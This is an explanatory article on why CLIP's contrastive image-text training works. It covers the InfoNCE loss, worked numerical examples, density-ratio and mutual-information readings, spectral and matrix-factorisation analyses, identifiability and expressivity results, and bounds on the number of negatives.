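# Why contrastive training on image-text pairs works: the theories behind CLIP and the data assumptions they rest on

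## How CLIP is trained and what a theory of it must explain

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a method for training neural networks on images paired with text, and also the name of the models OpenAI built with it in 2021. A trained CLIP model takes any image and any piece of text and returns a number, which is higher when the text suits the image. The model can therefore sort photographs into categories without first being given labelled examples of them. Someone writes each category's name into a short sentence, the model scores each sentence against the photograph, and the highest score determines the category.

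Researchers have offered several mathematical explanations of why contrastive training on image-text pairs works. The explanations address the same training procedure but make different assumptions about how images and captions are produced, which is the main reason they are hard to compare.

### Two encoders and one loss

A CLIP model consists of two neural networks. The image encoder $f$ turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers, its embedding $f(x)$, and the text encoder $g$ does the same for a text $t$. The two networks can have different designs, but their embeddings have the same number of entries, and the model rescales each embedding to length 1. The score of an image and a text is the inner product $f(x)\cdot g(t)$, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. Because both embeddings have length 1, the score is the cosine of the angle between them and lies between −1 and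 1.

Each training step draws a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs and computes all $N^2$ scores $s_{ij}=f(x_i)\cdot g(t_j)$. $N$ of these scores are for positive pairs, which match an image with its own caption, and the other $N^2-N$ are for negative pairs, which match an image with a caption from another pair. Nobody checks that the caption in a negative pair is wrong for the image.

Training then adjusts both networks to lower the following quantity, the symmetric InfoNCE loss, or contrastive loss for short:

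$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true caption for image $i$, out of all $N$ captions. The second is the probability that it assigns to the true image for caption $i$, out of all $N$ images. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, and it would reach zero only if the model assigned probability 1 to every correct match.

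The positive number $\tau$ is the temperature. Dividing the scores by a small temperature spreads them out, which allows the model to give the true caption a high probability. Suppose instead that $\tau$ were 1 and the batch held 32,768 pairs. Even if a model gave the true caption the highest possible score, 1, and every other caption the lowest, −1, the true caption's probability would be only $e/(e+32{,}767\,e^{-1})$, about 0.02%. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, the temperature starts at 0.07 and training adjusts it along with the network weights. The multiplier $1/\tau$ is capped at 100, so $\tau$ cannot fall below 0.01.

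### The loss for a batch of three

This example uses three image-text pairs with invented scores. The first photo shows a dog running along a beach, with the caption "a brown dog on the beach". The second shows a puppy on a sofa, and its owner wrote only "our dog". The third shows a teapot, with the caption "blue teapot".

| | "a brown dog on the beach" | "our dog" | "blue teapot" |
|---|---|---|---|
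| Beach photo | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Sofa photo | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Teapot photo | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the beach photo's scores become 4, 3 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.60, 20.09 and 1, which sum to 75.68. The true caption gets probability 54.60/75.68 = 0.721, and its negative logarithm is 0.327. The sofa photo's true caption gets probability 0.844, with a negative logarithm of 0.170, and the teapot photo's gets 0.665, with a negative logarithm of 0.408. The average negative logarithm over the three images is 0.301.

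The columns give the loss for matching each caption to its photo. For "A brown dog on the beach", the correct photo has a probability of 0.936, which gives a loss term of 0.066. For "Blue teapot", the probability is 0.787 and the term is 0.240. "Our dog" has a score of 0.3 with both dog photos, so the probability of its true photo is only 20.09/42.89 = 0.468, and the term is 0.759. The average over the captions is 0.355, and the total loss, the mean of the two directions, is 0.328. A model that gave every pair the same score would have a loss of log 3, or 1.099.

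Every photo in this batch matches its own caption best, but the caption "our dog" matches the sofa photo, its correct pair, no better than the beach photo. The loss runs in both directions to catch such cases. Halving the temperature to 0.05 lowers the overall loss to 0.172, but the term for "our dog" only falls from 0.759 to 0.702, because changing the temperature cannot break a tie. That term made up just under two fifths of the loss before and makes up about two thirds of it now, so a lower temperature concentrates training on the pairs that the model confuses. To break the tie, the model must find something in the sofa photo that fits "our dog" better than the beach photo does, and the sofa photo may contain no such thing.

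### Prediction by prompts

After training, zero-shot classification needs no further learning. OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement gives the case of sorting dogs from cats: write "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", score both sentences against the image, and answer with the class whose sentence scores higher. Such a sentence is a prompt. Practitioners often write several per class and average them. With $m$ prompts $p_{k,1},\dots,p_{k,m}$ for class $k$, the rule is, as Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, write it in slightly different notation,

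$$\hat{k}(x)=\arg\max_{k}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(x)\cdot g(p_{k,j}).$$

The prompts' embeddings do not depend on the image, so one can compute their average once per class and reuse it. These averages are the weights of a linear classifier on the image embedding, and they come from language. A linear probe has the same form, but its weights are learned from labelled images while the encoder stays frozen. OpenAI found that fitting a linear classifier on CLIP's features improved its ImageNet accuracy by almost 10%, so the embeddings held information about the classes that the prompt-based classifier did not use. A proof that some linear probe does well therefore does not explain zero-shot classification, which also requires the prompts to produce weights close to the right ones.

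### The results to explain

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768, so each batch yields more than a billion scores. CLIP reached a zero-shot accuracy of 76.2% on ImageNet, a benchmark in which each photograph must be assigned to one of 1,000 categories. This matched the original ResNet-50, a standard image network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples. An earlier system, Visual N-Grams, had reached a zero-shot accuracy of 11.5%. It used a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on 30 million Flickr photos with their titles, descriptions and tags.

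The CLIP paper cautions against reading the 65-point jump as a direct comparison of two methods, which also differ more than tenfold in the amount of training data. In small to medium experiments, OpenAI found that the contrastive loss was 4 to 10 times more efficient at zero-shot ImageNet classification than training a model to produce the text from the image. So the choice of loss accounts for some of the gain, but it shouldn't be credited with all of it.

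OpenAI's intuition was that to pick the right text out of 32,768, a model has to recognise many visual concepts and connect them with their names. A theory has to turn this intuition into an argument that is also consistent with CLIP's weaknesses. CLIP did only slightly better than guessing at counting objects or judging how close the nearest car in a photo was. It read handwritten digits with 88% accuracy, compared with 99.75% for people, and its answers could change with the wording of the prompt.

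Theory has also done badly at explaining the effect of batch size. Practitioners found that more negative pairs help. *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that most earlier bounds on the gap between training loss and true loss grow with the number of negatives $m$, in proportion to $m/\sqrt{n}$ or $\log m/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training images. Taken at face value, those bounds suggest that adding negatives should make generalization worse. The paper derives bounds that shrink as $m$ grows.

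The method is still widely used. *Clipstral* (2026), from Mistral, describes a pair of encoders for searching, classifying and deduplicating images, trained with CLIP's loss on a pool of about 7.6 billion image-text pairs. The best model in its comparison, from Meta, reaches 85.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. Contrastive image encoders also supply the visual input of larger language models, such as *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026).

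### Contrastive learning from images alone

The same kind of loss works without any text. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which makes each positive pair by altering one image twice. Each copy gets a random crop, colour distortion and blur. One encoder processes both copies, and a small network, discarded after training, processes the encoder's output. Training teaches the model to pick out each copy's partner from the rest of the batch. A batch of $N$ images gives $2N$ copies, so each copy has one partner and $2(N-1)$ negatives, or 16,382 at SimCLR's largest batch size of 8,192.

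A linear probe on SimCLR's embeddings reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, close to CLIP's 76.2%. The two results measure different things because the probe is trained with ImageNet's labels, while CLIP classifies images from text prompts without that training. SimCLR can't be prompted this way because it has no text encoder.

The more informative result for theory is that when Chen and colleagues used only one kind of alteration, the model learned poor embeddings even though it could match the copies almost perfectly. With cropping, they suspected a shortcut. Two crops of one photo usually have similar colours, and a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell one photo's crops from another's, so the model need not learn what the photo shows. Distorting the colours removes this shortcut. Probe accuracy rose from 59.6% to 64.5% as they increased the distortion from one eighth strength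 to full strength and added blur.

In SimCLR, an engineer decides what the two copies of an image have in common, whereas in CLIP, what an image and its text share depends on what people happened to write next to the picture. A theory of CLIP has to describe this shared content in some way.

### Hidden variables and what it means to recover them

The usual description invokes hidden variables: quantities that nobody records but that determine what the image and the caption look like. For the beach photo they would include the animal, the place, the camera angle and the language its owner writes in. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, sort such variables by what they affect. In the simplest version of their scheme,

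$$x = a(c,u), \qquad t = b(c,v),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are unknown functions that generate the image and the text. The shared factors $c$ affect both; the animal and the place belong here. The private factors $u$ affect only the image, like the camera angle or the exact shape of the waves. The private factors $v$ affect only the text, like the choice of English over French. Daunhawer and colleagues also allow factors that touch both sides but can change on the way, as when a caption calls a reddish dog brown.

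An image $x$ and its caption $t$ are conditionally independent given a variable $c$ if, once $c$ is known, neither carries further information about the other, so that $p(x,t\mid c)=p(x\mid c)\,p(t\mid c)$. This is plausible if $c$ covers everything the image and caption have in common, because someone who already knows that a photo shows a brown dog on a beach learns nothing more about it from the caption's exact wording. It fails if $c$ is only the class "dog". Suppose one dog photo in ten shows a beach, and captions mention a beach only when there is one. Reading the word "beach" then raises the chance of a beach in the photo from 10% to 100%, even though the class was already known. Mehta and Harchaoui object on the same ground to theories that assume conditional independence, since a coarse label such as "cat" is unlikely to explain all the dependence between an image and its caption.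 They instead assume that the caption carries whatever the image could reveal about the label. The caption "a cat asleep on the sofa" meets this condition, but "our little friend" does not.

Identifiability is a stronger property than good classification. Hidden factors are identifiable if every encoder that reaches the lowest possible loss recovers them, up to a stated class of transformations. Suppose the shared factors are the size of the dog and the time of day. One optimal encoder might store the two separately, while another stores their sum and difference, from which both factors can still be computed. Block identifiability allows this kind of mixing. ItAllows the embedding to be any invertible function of the group of shared factors, $\hat{c}=h(c)$, where $h$ is unknown and need not keep the factors separate. If another encoder reached the same loss but did not encode the time of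 day, the factors would not be identifiable even as a block.

Images alone do not give such guarantees. Suppose two hidden factors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and plot them as a point in the plane. Rotating the plane doesn't change their distribution, and a generator that first undoes the rotation produces the same photographs from the rotated factors. So no number of photographs is enough to tell which pair of factors is the real one. Daunhawer and colleagues cite a general impossibility result of this kind from 1999 for nonlinear generators. A second view of the same scene can remove the ambiguity if it shares some signal with the first and otherwise differs enough, and a caption might serve as that view.

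### Why the loss needs an assumption about the data

Any proof that CLIP classifies images well must include a premise about what captions describe, because the formula for the contrastive loss doesn't specify this. If the captions of 400 million photographs named the camera and lens instead of describing what the photos show, a model could still lower the loss, because photographs carry traces of the equipment used. But the model would be unlikely to learn to classify images with prompts such as "a photo of a dog". The premise about captions is a generative assumption, meaning a stated model of how image and caption arise, usually from hidden variables.

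In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways of using such a premise. Some researchers hold that contrastive training makes embeddings insensitive to nuisance factors, while others hold that it recovers the factors that generated the data. Zaliaduonis and colleagues favour the second view. They fairly object that the first leaves open which factors count as nuisance, and that a factor that is a nuisance in one task may decide the answer in another. But recovery requires positive pairs that vary enough, and where they do not, the network's design has to compensate. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) had already argued that explanations must include the network's own tendencies, its inductive bias, as well as the loss.

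So a theory may need assumptions about both data and networks, and researchers have chosen different ones. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes the data assumptions in several of these works as "related but sometimes subtly different". Researchers also use different kinds of evidence to answer different questions.

| Kind of evidence | Question it answers | What it takes for granted |
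|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the loss alone | What do the scores measure when the loss is as low as it can be? | Pairs come from some joint distribution |
| Error bounds for zero-shot classification | How often can the prompted classifier be wrong? | A stated link between image, caption and class |
| Proofs of identifiability | Which hidden factors must the embeddings contain? | A model of how the factors produce image and caption, and a perfectly minimised loss |
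| Analyses of gradient descent | Which features does training actually pick up? | Simplified data and small networks |
| Measurements on trained models | Do real models behave as a theory predicts? | The measured quantity matches the one in the theory |

Many of the proofs concern the population loss, which averages over the true distribution of pairs instead of a finite sample, so they don't address how much data is enough. Proofs about the loss alone lead to the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an image and a text are to occur together than if they were independent. Analyses of gradient descent depend on the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the task-relevant part of an input relative to its random part. If the task is to recognise dogs, a close-up of a dog has a high ratio, and a photo of a crowded beach with a dog in it has a low one.

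## What the loss learns when nothing is assumed about how pairs arise

Suppose only that image-text pairs come from some joint distribution $p(x,t)$. The captions may describe the photos, name the camera or make no sense at all. It is still possible to work out exactly which scores minimise CLIP's loss. Up to a constant, the best score for an image and a text is the temperature times the logarithm of their density ratio,

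$$r(x,t)=\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)},$$

where $p(x)$ and $p(t)$ are the frequencies of the image and the text taken separately.

### From the loss to the density ratio

Take a very large batch. The denominators in the loss add up $e^{s/\tau}$ over all $N$ captions or all $N$ images. Divided by $N$, each sum approaches an average over the true distribution. The division lowers the loss by $\log N$, a constant that has no effect on which scores are best. What remains is the population loss:

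$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_{p(x,t)}\left[\log\frac{e^{s(x,t)/\tau}}{\mathbb{E}_{t'\sim p(t)}\,e^{s(x,t')/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s(x,t)/\tau}}{\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(x)}\,e^{s(x',t)/\tau}}\right]$$

Now fix an image $x$ and define

$$q(t\mid x)=p(t)\,\frac{e^{s(x,t)/\tau}}{\mathbb{E}_{t'\sim p(t)}\,e^{s(x,t')/\tau}}.$$

These numbers are positive and sum to 1 over all texts, so $q$ is a probability distribution, the model's guess at which captions go with $x$. The first fraction in the loss is $q(t\mid x)/p(t)$. Bringing in the true distribution $p(t\mid x)$ splits its contribution in two:

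$$-\mathbb{E}\log\frac{q(t\mid x)}{p(t)}=-\mathbb{E}\log\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p(t)}+\mathbb{E}\log\frac{p(t\mid x)}{q(t\mid x)}$$

The first term on the right does not involve the model. Since $p(t\mid x)/p(t)$ equals $r(x,t)$, it is minus the average log density ratio, and that average is the mutual information $I$ between image and text. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over images. This divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. The same steps work for the caption-to-image half of the loss, so

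$$\mathcal{L}=-I+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(t\mid x)\,\|\,q(t\mid x)\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x\mid t)\,\|\,q(x\mid t)\big).$$

*A Mathematical Perspective On Contrastive Learning* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2025) proves that the loss has this form and uses that result to treat contrastive training as estimating probability distributions.

The loss is lowest when both guesses are right. A correct guess about captions requires $e^{s/\tau}=A(x)\,r(x,t)$, where the factor $A$ may depend on the image but not on the text. A correct guess about images requires $e^{s/\tau}=B(t)\,r(x,t)$. If every image has some chance of occurring with every text, then $A(x)=B(t)$ for all pairs, which is possible only if both are the same constant. Therefore

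$$s(x,t)=\tau\log r(x,t)+\text{constant}.$$

A loss that ran only from images to captions would constrain the score less. Li and colleagues show that its minimisers are $\tau\log r(x,t)$ plus any function of the image. Such a score still ranks the captions for one photo correctly, but it can misrank the photos for one caption.

In zero-shot classification, an optimal model therefore picks the prompt with the highest density ratio, which need not be the most likely caption. Suppose a corgi photo would be captioned "dog" 50% of the time and "corgi" 5% of the time, while 10% of all captions in the collection are "dog" and 0.05% are "corgi". The ratios are 0.5/0.1 = 5 for "dog" and 0.05/0.0005 = 100 for "corgi", so the model picks "corgi". Dividing by $p(t)$, the caption's overall frequency, removes the advantage of common words. Baptista and colleagues describe this rule as maximum likelihood,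 because it selects the text that makes the image most probable.

### A world with two photos and two captions

A very small example makes these quantities concrete. Here are the joint probabilities for two photos and two captions:

| | "dog" | "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Cat photo | 0.1 | 0.4 |

One pair in five has the wrong caption. Each photo and each caption has a total probability of 0.5, so shuffled captions would put 0.25 in every cell. The density ratios are 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 for matching pairs and 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 for mismatched ones, with logarithms 0.470 and −0.916. The mutual information is their average over actual pairs, 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2 × 0.916, or about 0.193 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits.)

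In an optimal model, $s/\tau$ is log 4, or 1.386, higher for matching pairs than for mismatched ones. Embeddings with a single entry can achieve this if the dog photo and "dog" are both +1 and the cat photo and "cat" are both −1. Matching pairs then score 1 and mismatched pairs score −1, so a temperature of 1.443 produces the right gap. At a temperature of 0.01, the lowest that CLIP allows, the two cosines would need to differ by only 0.014. A cosine from a CLIP model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature.

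The population loss is −0.193 at the optimum and 0 for a model that scores all pairs equally. An overconfident model that gives the matching caption a probability of 90%, instead of the true 80%, picks the same captions as the optimal model but has a higher loss of −0.148. The loss is lowest when the model gives the wrong caption its true probability of 20%, so it does not push mismatched pairs apart without limit.

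### Mutual information as an explanation

Because the divergences cannot be negative, $-\mathcal{L}$ never exceeds the mutual information, and the two are equal only at the optimum. In *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) restate this result for CLIP's symmetric loss and note that early work used such bounds to explain the success of contrastive training. According to that explanation, lowering the loss increases the information that the two embeddings share, which makes the embeddings better.

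The bound estimated from a batch of $N$ pairs is $\log N$ minus the batch loss. Because the loss cannot be negative, the estimate cannot exceed $\log N$, which is about 10.4 nats for CLIP's batches of 32,768, however much information images and captions share.

A more serious problem, which appears even with two photos, is that mutual information depends on how predictable the pairing is, not on which caption goes with which photo. If the captions are swapped so that dog photos carry the caption "cat" four times out of five, the mutual information is still 0.193 nats, but a model trained on these pairs would label dogs as cats.

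In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) objected more generally that mutual information does not change when an invertible function rearranges an embedding, even if the new arrangement is harder to use. In their thought experiment, a PNG file carries all the information in the pixels because the compression is lossless, but a linear classifier would probably do worse on the file's bits than on the pixels.

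Tschannen and colleagues backed this up with experiments on handwritten digits. They cut each digit into a top and a bottom half, trained encoders to match the halves, and fitted a linear classifier to the embedding of the top half. The same kind of classifier reached about 85% accuracy on raw pixels. One experiment used encoders that were invertible by design, so the mutual information was at its maximum whatever the weights were, but training still improved the classifier's accuracy. They then trained an encoder of the same design to make a linear classifier fail, and its embeddings were worse than raw pixels, although the mutual information was again maximal. When they compared functions for scoring a pair of embeddings, simple ones close to an inner product gave a looser bound on mutual information than a small neural network did, but led to more accurate classifiers.

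The argument about invertible functions holds at any scale, so it applies to web images and captions even though they differ greatly from digit halves. It counts against mutual information as an explanation but doesn't affect the density-ratio result. CLIP's optimum fixes the score of every pair, and the score has to be an inner product. Applying an arbitrary invertible function to the image embeddings would lose no information, but it would change the inner products and generally raise the loss. Some of what makes the embeddings useful must therefore come from the simple form of the score.

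### Training as matrix factorisation

An inner-product score also connects contrastive training to a standard problem in linear algebra, the approximation of a large matrix by a product of two thin ones. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2023), in *On the Generalization of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, start from a matrix with a row for every possible image and a column for every possible text. The entry for a pair is

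$$\tilde{P}_{x,t}=\frac{p(x,t)}{\sqrt{p(x)\,p(t)}}.$$

This is the normalised co-occurrence matrix. For the two photos, every joint probability is divided by 0.5, which gives entries of 0.8 and 0.2. A singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each multiplied by a number, its singular value, that gives its strength:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}=1\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}+0.6\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

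The pattern with singular value 1 occurs in every matrix of this kind and reflects only how common each image and text is. The pattern with singular value 0.6 separates dogs from cats. Its singular value would be 0 if the captions were random and 1 if they were always right.

Zhang and colleagues replace CLIP's loss with a relative that is easier to analyse, the spectral loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spec}}=-2\,\mathbb{E}_{p(x,t)}\big[f(x)\cdot g(t)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(t)}\big[(f(x)\cdot g(t))^2\big]$$

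It raises the scores of positive pairs as CLIP's loss does, but it penalises the squares of the negative scores instead of their exponentials. To see what it computes, multiply each image embedding by $\sqrt{p(x)}$ and each text embedding by $\sqrt{p(t)}$, and measure how far their products are from the matrix:

$$\sum_{x,t}\left(\frac{p(x,t)}{\sqrt{p(x)p(t)}}-\sqrt{p(x)p(t)}\;f(x)\cdot g(t)\right)^2$$

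Expanding the square gives three terms. The first contains no embeddings, the second is $-2\,\mathbb{E}_{p(x,t)}[f\cdot g]$, and the third is $\mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(t)}[(f\cdot g)^2]$. The squared error therefore equals the spectral loss plus a constant, so minimising one minimises the other. By a classical theorem, the best approximation with $k$-entry embeddings keeps the $k$ patterns with the largest singular values.

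With one entry, the best embeddings for the two photos keep only the uninformative pattern, and every pair scores 1. With two entries, the scores are the density ratios, 1.6 and 0.4. CLIP's loss leads instead to the logarithm of the ratio, which took only one entry to represent in the same world, so the theorem is exact for the spectral loss but only suggestive for CLIP. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues introduced the image-only version of the spectral loss, in which rows and columns both stand for altered copies of images, in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (2021). Zhang and colleagues report that the spectral loss performs about as well as InfoNCE on visual tasks.

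Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data*, keep CLIP's loss and simplify the encoders instead. Each encoder is a single matrix, $G_1$ for images and $G_2$ for texts, and the embeddings are not rescaled to length 1. For $n$ pairs, they define

$$S=\frac1n\sum_i\beta_i\,x_i t_i^{\top}-\frac1n\sum_{i\neq j}\beta_{ij}\,x_i t_j^{\top},$$

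a weighted tally of which image features occur with which text features in positive pairs, minus the same tally for negative pairs. Differentiating CLIP's loss gives the weights. A negative pair counts in proportion to the probability that the model currently assigns to it, so the pairs that the model confuses count most. Nakada and colleagues prove that a gradient step on the loss is also a step towards a larger value of $\mathrm{tr}(G_1SG_2^{\top})$. They add a penalty that keeps the encoders from growing without limit, and with it the best encoders for a fixed $S$ consist of its leading singular vectors.

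But $S$ changes during training because its weights depend on the scores. Each step moves towards the SVD of the current $S$, so the result does not identify where training ends. The exception is a simplified loss without logarithms or exponentials, for which $S$ is always the ordinary covariance between image and text features. If the two photos and the two captions are coded as +1 and −1, that covariance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which equals the informative singular value.

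Baptista and colleagues fully solve CLIP's population loss by assuming that images and texts are jointly Gaussian vectors and that both encoders are linear, again without rescaling. The best encoders come from a truncated SVD of the covariance between image and text, after a rescaling that removes the variances and correlations within each. With enough entries in the embeddings, the model predicts the correct average text for each image and vice versa, but the wrong spread around those averages. Suppose the image and text are single numbers, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. If the text number is 1, the image number has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.64. The trained model gets the mean right but leaves the variance at 1, its value before the text is known. The true log density ratio contains squares of the two numbers, which a product of linear encoders cannot produce.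 The claim that CLIP learns the density ratio therefore holds only if the encoders are flexible enough to express it.

### Alignment and uniformity

Another reading of the loss concerns the positions of the embeddings. Splitting the logarithms in the population loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{p(x,t)}[f(x)\cdot g(t)]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\log\mathbb{E}_{t'}\,e^{f(x)\cdot g(t')/\tau}+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_t\log\mathbb{E}_{x'}\,e^{f(x')\cdot g(t)/\tau}.$$

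The first term falls as positive pairs move closer together, and the other two fall as unrelated images and texts move apart. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) calls these two tendencies alignment and uniformity. Alignment alone could place every input at the same point. Uniformity prevents this by spreading the embeddings over the hypersphere, which is the set of all embeddings of length 1.

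The alignment-and-uniformity reading suits image-only training, where both members of a positive pair are copies of one photograph and can plausibly share one embedding. Uesaka and colleagues object that perfect alignment is often unrealistic for images and text, because one caption fits many images and one image fits many captions. In the two-photo world, which is an extreme case, the dog and cat photos each occur with both captions, so perfect alignment would put all four embeddings at the same point and give a loss of 0. The optimal embeddings of +1 and −1 have an average positive score of 0.6 instead of 1, and a lower loss of −0.193. Alignment and uniformity correctly describe the two forces in the loss, but the density ratio determines where they balance.

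### Which distributions two encoders can represent

The derivation at the start allowed any scoring function, but CLIP's score must be the inner product of an image embedding and a text embedding, each computed by a separate network. *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Stuart and Wolf, 2026) shows that such a score can still express essentially all joint distributions of images and text, or of any other two kinds of data. If the mutual information is finite and the encoders can approximate any continuous function, some pair of encoders brings the model as close as desired to the true joint distribution.

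The result still holds for embeddings of length 1 as long as training can adjust the temperature. A fixed temperature limits how large a log density ratio the model can express, but lowering the temperature enough removes that limit.

The theorem doesn't limit how many entries the embeddings may need, however. Stuart and Wolf give an example in which each "image" $x$ and each "text" $t$ is a single number between −1 and 1, and the log density ratio is $\cos(\pi(x-t))+\cos(2\pi(x-t))$ up to a constant. Four entries represent it exactly: the sine and cosine of $\pi x$ and $2\pi x$, suitably scaled. With fewer than four, the error stays above a fixed positive amount whatever encoders one uses, so the embeddings here need twice as many entries as the two inputs combined.

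Uesaka and colleagues had made a related argument about cosine similarity in general. The scores of $N$ images and $N$ texts form a table. If the embeddings have $d$ entries, the table's rank, which is its number of linearly independent rows, is at most $d$, or $d+1$ after adding a constant. The table of log density ratios may have rank as high as $N$, so matching it exactly can require embeddings with about as many entries as there are distinct things in the data. For example, if the two-photo world is extended to 1,000 equally common classes, each with its own caption and the same chance of every wrong caption, an exact match takes 999 entries.

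An approximate match needs far fewer dimensions. In 512 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so a model can keep thousands of classes nearly equally far apart. Uesaka and colleagues found mixed evidence on how much the rank limit hurts real models. Their alternative to CLIP represents each input as a set of weighted points and compares two sets with a nonlinear function. They prove that this method can approximate any log density ratio under certain conditions. After training on a dataset of about 3 million captioned images, the average accuracy of linear probes on 13 benchmarks rose from 67.0% for CLIP to 69.0% for the better of two versions. But a variant that compared the sets with a plain inner product, and so had the old rank limit, reached an average zero-shot accuracy of 27.25%, slightly above the 27.04% of its nonlinear counterpart.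 The rank of the score table therefore does not seem to be what held back zero-shot classification in these models.

With three or more kinds of data, Stuart and Wolf find a limit that longer embeddings cannot remove. A common extension of CLIP scores a combination of, say, picture, sound and text by adding up the scores of the three pairs. Suppose the picture shows a dog or a cat, the sound is a bark or a meow, and the text reads "matching" or "mismatched", with all correct combinations equally likely. Any two of the three are independent, yet together they determine the third. No sum of pairwise scores can represent this. Stuart and Wolf prove that such sums can match the dependence between every pair of data types at once, but cannot represent every joint distribution. Their remedy, Hadamard-CLIP, multiplies the embeddings of all the inputs entry by entry and sums the products using learned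 weights. It can approximate any joint distribution, and users can still compute embeddings in advance. These theorems show that suitable encoders exist, but Stuart and Wolf leave open whether gradient descent finds them.

### Ranking and the number of negatives

A trained model never reaches the exact minimum of the loss, so it matters how much performance drops when the loss is slightly above it. Li and colleagues bound this drop for retrieval, the task of finding the right text for an image or the reverse. They measure the probability that a true caption scores higher than a random one, counting a tie as half. Any score that minimises the contrastive loss also maximises this probability, because the logarithm preserves the order of the density ratios. If a model's loss is $\delta$ nats above the minimum, the probability is at most $\sqrt{2\delta}$ below its best possible value. Near-optimal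 scores also keep nearly all the information an image contains about its caption, a property called approximate sufficiency.

In the two-photo world, the best possible ranking probability is only 0.65, because one caption in five is wrong and a random caption is often identical to the true one. A model that scores all pairs equally gets 0.5, a shortfall of 0.15, while the bound allows 0.62. The overconfident model has a $\delta$ of 0.044, for which the bound allows a shortfall of 0.30, but it ranks captions perfectly, so its actual shortfall is 0. The guarantee holds but is loose, and it is useful only when the loss is very close to its minimum.

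Li and colleagues use the same framework to correct the theory of negative pairs, which had predicted that more negatives make generalization worse. Earlier analyses mostly took the expected loss with $m$ negatives as their target and counted only the error from having $n$ training images. Li and colleagues instead target the loss against all possible negatives, so using only $m$ of them adds an error that shrinks as $m$ grows. When all images share the same negatives, as in CLIP, the total error is of order $1/\sqrt m+1/\sqrt n$. When each image has its own independently drawn negatives, and labels confirm that these are wrong matches, the total error is of order $1/m+1/\sqrt n$. In both cases, adding negatives helps little once the $1/\sqrt n$ term dominates.

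For shared negatives, the term in the bound that shrinks as $m$ grows has a factor of $e^{4B/\tau}$, where $B$ is the largest possible score. With $B=1$ and CLIP's minimum temperature of 0.01, this factor is $e^{400}$, a number with 174 digits. No real dataset could make such a bound informative, so only its dependence on $m$ and $n$ can be compared with experiments.

Li and colleagues made that comparison by training CLIP models on 6, 10 and 14 million pairs while varying the number of distinct examples used as negatives from 1% of the dataset to all of it. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and retrieval on two other benchmarks improved with more negatives and then levelled off, as predicted. In theory, performance should level off near $n$ negatives if they are shared and near $\sqrt n$ if they are independent, or about 3,700 for 14 million pairs. The measured point lay between the two, closer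 to $n$. They conclude that the error in practice falls faster than $1/\sqrt m$.

### Why the density ratio should help with a task

These results hold whatever the captions describe. They hold equally for captions that name only the camera, though training on such captions would do little to teach a model to recognise dogs.

Two of the papers show what has to be added. Zhang and colleagues introduce a labelling error $\alpha$, the probability that an image and its caption belong to different classes. For the spectral loss with $k$-dimensional embeddings, they bound the error of a linear probe by a constant times $\alpha/(1-\sigma_{k+1}^2)$, plus terms for finite data. Here $\sigma_{k+1}$ is the largest singular value that the embeddings leave out. Computing $\alpha$ requires knowing the classes, while the singular values depend only on the pairs.

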